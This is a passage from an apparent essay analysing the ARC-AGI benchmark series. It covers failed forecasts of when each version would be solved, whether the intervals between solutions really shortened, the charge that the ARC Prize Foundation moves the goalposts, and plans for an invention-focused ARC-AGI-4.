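| December 2025 | Knoop: ARC-AGI-3 will require new ideas | 99.9% in September 2026 | Untestable |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize: people will stay more efficient in their actions | Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels | Too slow |
| March 2026 | Donkers: only a new paradigm will saturate ARC-AGI-3 | A commercial language model did | Too slow |

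None of these forecasts overestimated how fast AI would progress. One reason may be that people who build a test to expose what AI lacks are likely to believe that the lack is serious.

### Why the intervals got shorter

The apparent acceleration from 61 months to 13 to 6 depends largely on when the first count starts. If it starts in June 2024, when ARC Prize backed ARC-AGI-1 with a million dollars, o3-preview came six months later and the sequence becomes 6, 13, 6.

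There is a case for starting from the launch of ARC Prize, because few researchers knew of the benchmark before then. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that in an informal survey of AI researchers in the San Francisco area before the launch, about nine in ten knew of Chollet, but only one or two in ten had heard of the benchmark, and half of those were confusing it with another test called ARC. Chollet said this was because researchers take up a benchmark when others publish progress on it, and hardly anyone was making progress on this one. According to ARC Prize, at least seven well-funded startups changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI after the launch, and several large companies started internal projects. The Decoder argues that once there is a target and a reward, "labs will optimize until they hit the number".

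But neglect can't fully explain the low scores of the first five years. The 2020 contest drew 913 teams, and the best solved a fifth of the tasks. A million-dollar prize in 2020 would probably not have produced an 85% score in six months, because the language models available then were much weaker than those competitors had in 2024.

Once scores began to climb, the climb took two to five months on each version. On ARC-AGI-1, the best commercial model answering directly scored 18% in September 2024, three months before o3-preview. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% in November 2025, five months before GPT-5.5 reached 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score was 7.8% in July 2026, two months before Astra. These times show little trend. The shortening was mainly in the flat period before each climb, and the designers partly control the length of that period because they decide when to release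 a new test.

The 85% target refers to the share of tasks solved on the grid puzzles, but to a score for efficient play on the games. The model that passed the threshold was also the first for which ARC Prize reported results from the more generous harness. The designers built ARC-AGI-2 around the mistakes of the reasoning models of the day, so scores could rise quickly with a later model that had different weaknesses, even if progress in general had not sped up.

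The best evidence for fast progress comes from two ARC-AGI-3 scores obtained with the same Standard harness. GPT-5.5, which had recently solved ARC-AGI-2, scored 0.43% in May 2026, so the ARC-AGI-3 games were not easy for a model that had mastered ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and a change of harness can't explain the rise. This evidence is limited to two models on one test.

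I would not trust any curve drawn through the three versions to predict how long ARC-AGI-4 will last, because they give only two changes in interval and differ in format, rules and budget. They do support the more modest conclusion that a score near zero at launch is poor evidence that a test will last for years.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Each time a system solves a version, the Foundation says that this is not AGI and releases a harder one. This understandably annoys people, because low scores count as evidence that AI is missing something, but high scores are then not accepted as evidence that AI has gained it.

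The Foundation defends itself by saying it never promised otherwise. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI was not "an acid test for AGI" and that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, the method is to replace each test once it is solved. Knoop later described it as a loop in which the designers keep improving the benchmark in response to progress until the gap between people and machines reaches zero.

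A reply written on the day of the o3 result could be an excuse invented after the fact. The statements about ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence because they came before any leading model had scored even 1%. "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI," Donkers told Push to Talk. So the Foundation did not change its account of what solving the games would mean once Astra had solved them.

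I think the charge has more force against some of what Knoop said in 2024. Knoop called the benchmark's survival since 2019 "probably the strongest set of empirical evidence" that Chollet's definition of intelligence was broadly right. If surviving for five years supports the definition, then being beaten within months has to count against it, at least a little. Knoop also expected a system that reached 85% to bring high accuracy and few hallucinations (confident false statements) to everyday AI products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on ARC-AGI-1, but it was one of the models that rarely passed all five of *PotARCin*'s tests on new puzzles. Either the 85% mark meant less than Knoop thought, or these systems reached it in a way Knoop had not foreseen.

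Kamradt defends the series by saying it makes a "falsifiable claim" that people can do these problems and AI cannot, so we don't have AGI. For ARC-AGI-3, Astra falsified the claim that AI cannot do them. The conclusion that we don't have AGI is harder to falsify, because the Foundation can always look for another kind of problem. Chollet's criterion would eventually settle the question, but only if somebody specifies how long the designers must search without success before giving up.

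### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a solver to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. In September 2026, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version then makes further improvements. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation and have sketched how their symbolic solver might attempt it.

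Besides the simplicity of the games, the organisers give recent mathematics as a reason for moving on. Faisal reports that they cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, as signs that AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Presumably, they think people are still needed to come up with the ideas and the questions.

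Human and machine innovation are getting harder to distinguish. On its page defining AGI, ARC Prize states that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". That claim is hard to reconcile with machines that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, if a proof counts as a discovery. In December 2025, Knoop described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well within the realm of science fiction".

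A test of invention is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's criterion of tasks that ordinary people find easy, because most people rarely have a new idea on demand. If ARC-AGI-4 requires small inventions, such as a new way to use an unfamiliar tool, ordinary testers might manage them in a 90-minute session. If it requires more, it will measure an ability that most people lack as well. Invention is harder to score than a grid puzzle, which has one right answer, or a game, which has a last level, because nobody can list in advance every good idea a solver might have.

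Faisal reports no forecast of how long ARC-AGI-4 should last. The closest is Summify's summary of an interview with Chollet, which puts AGI as early as 2030, perhaps around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. Going from version 4 in early 2027 to version 6 or 7 in early 2030 would require a new version every 12 to 18 months.
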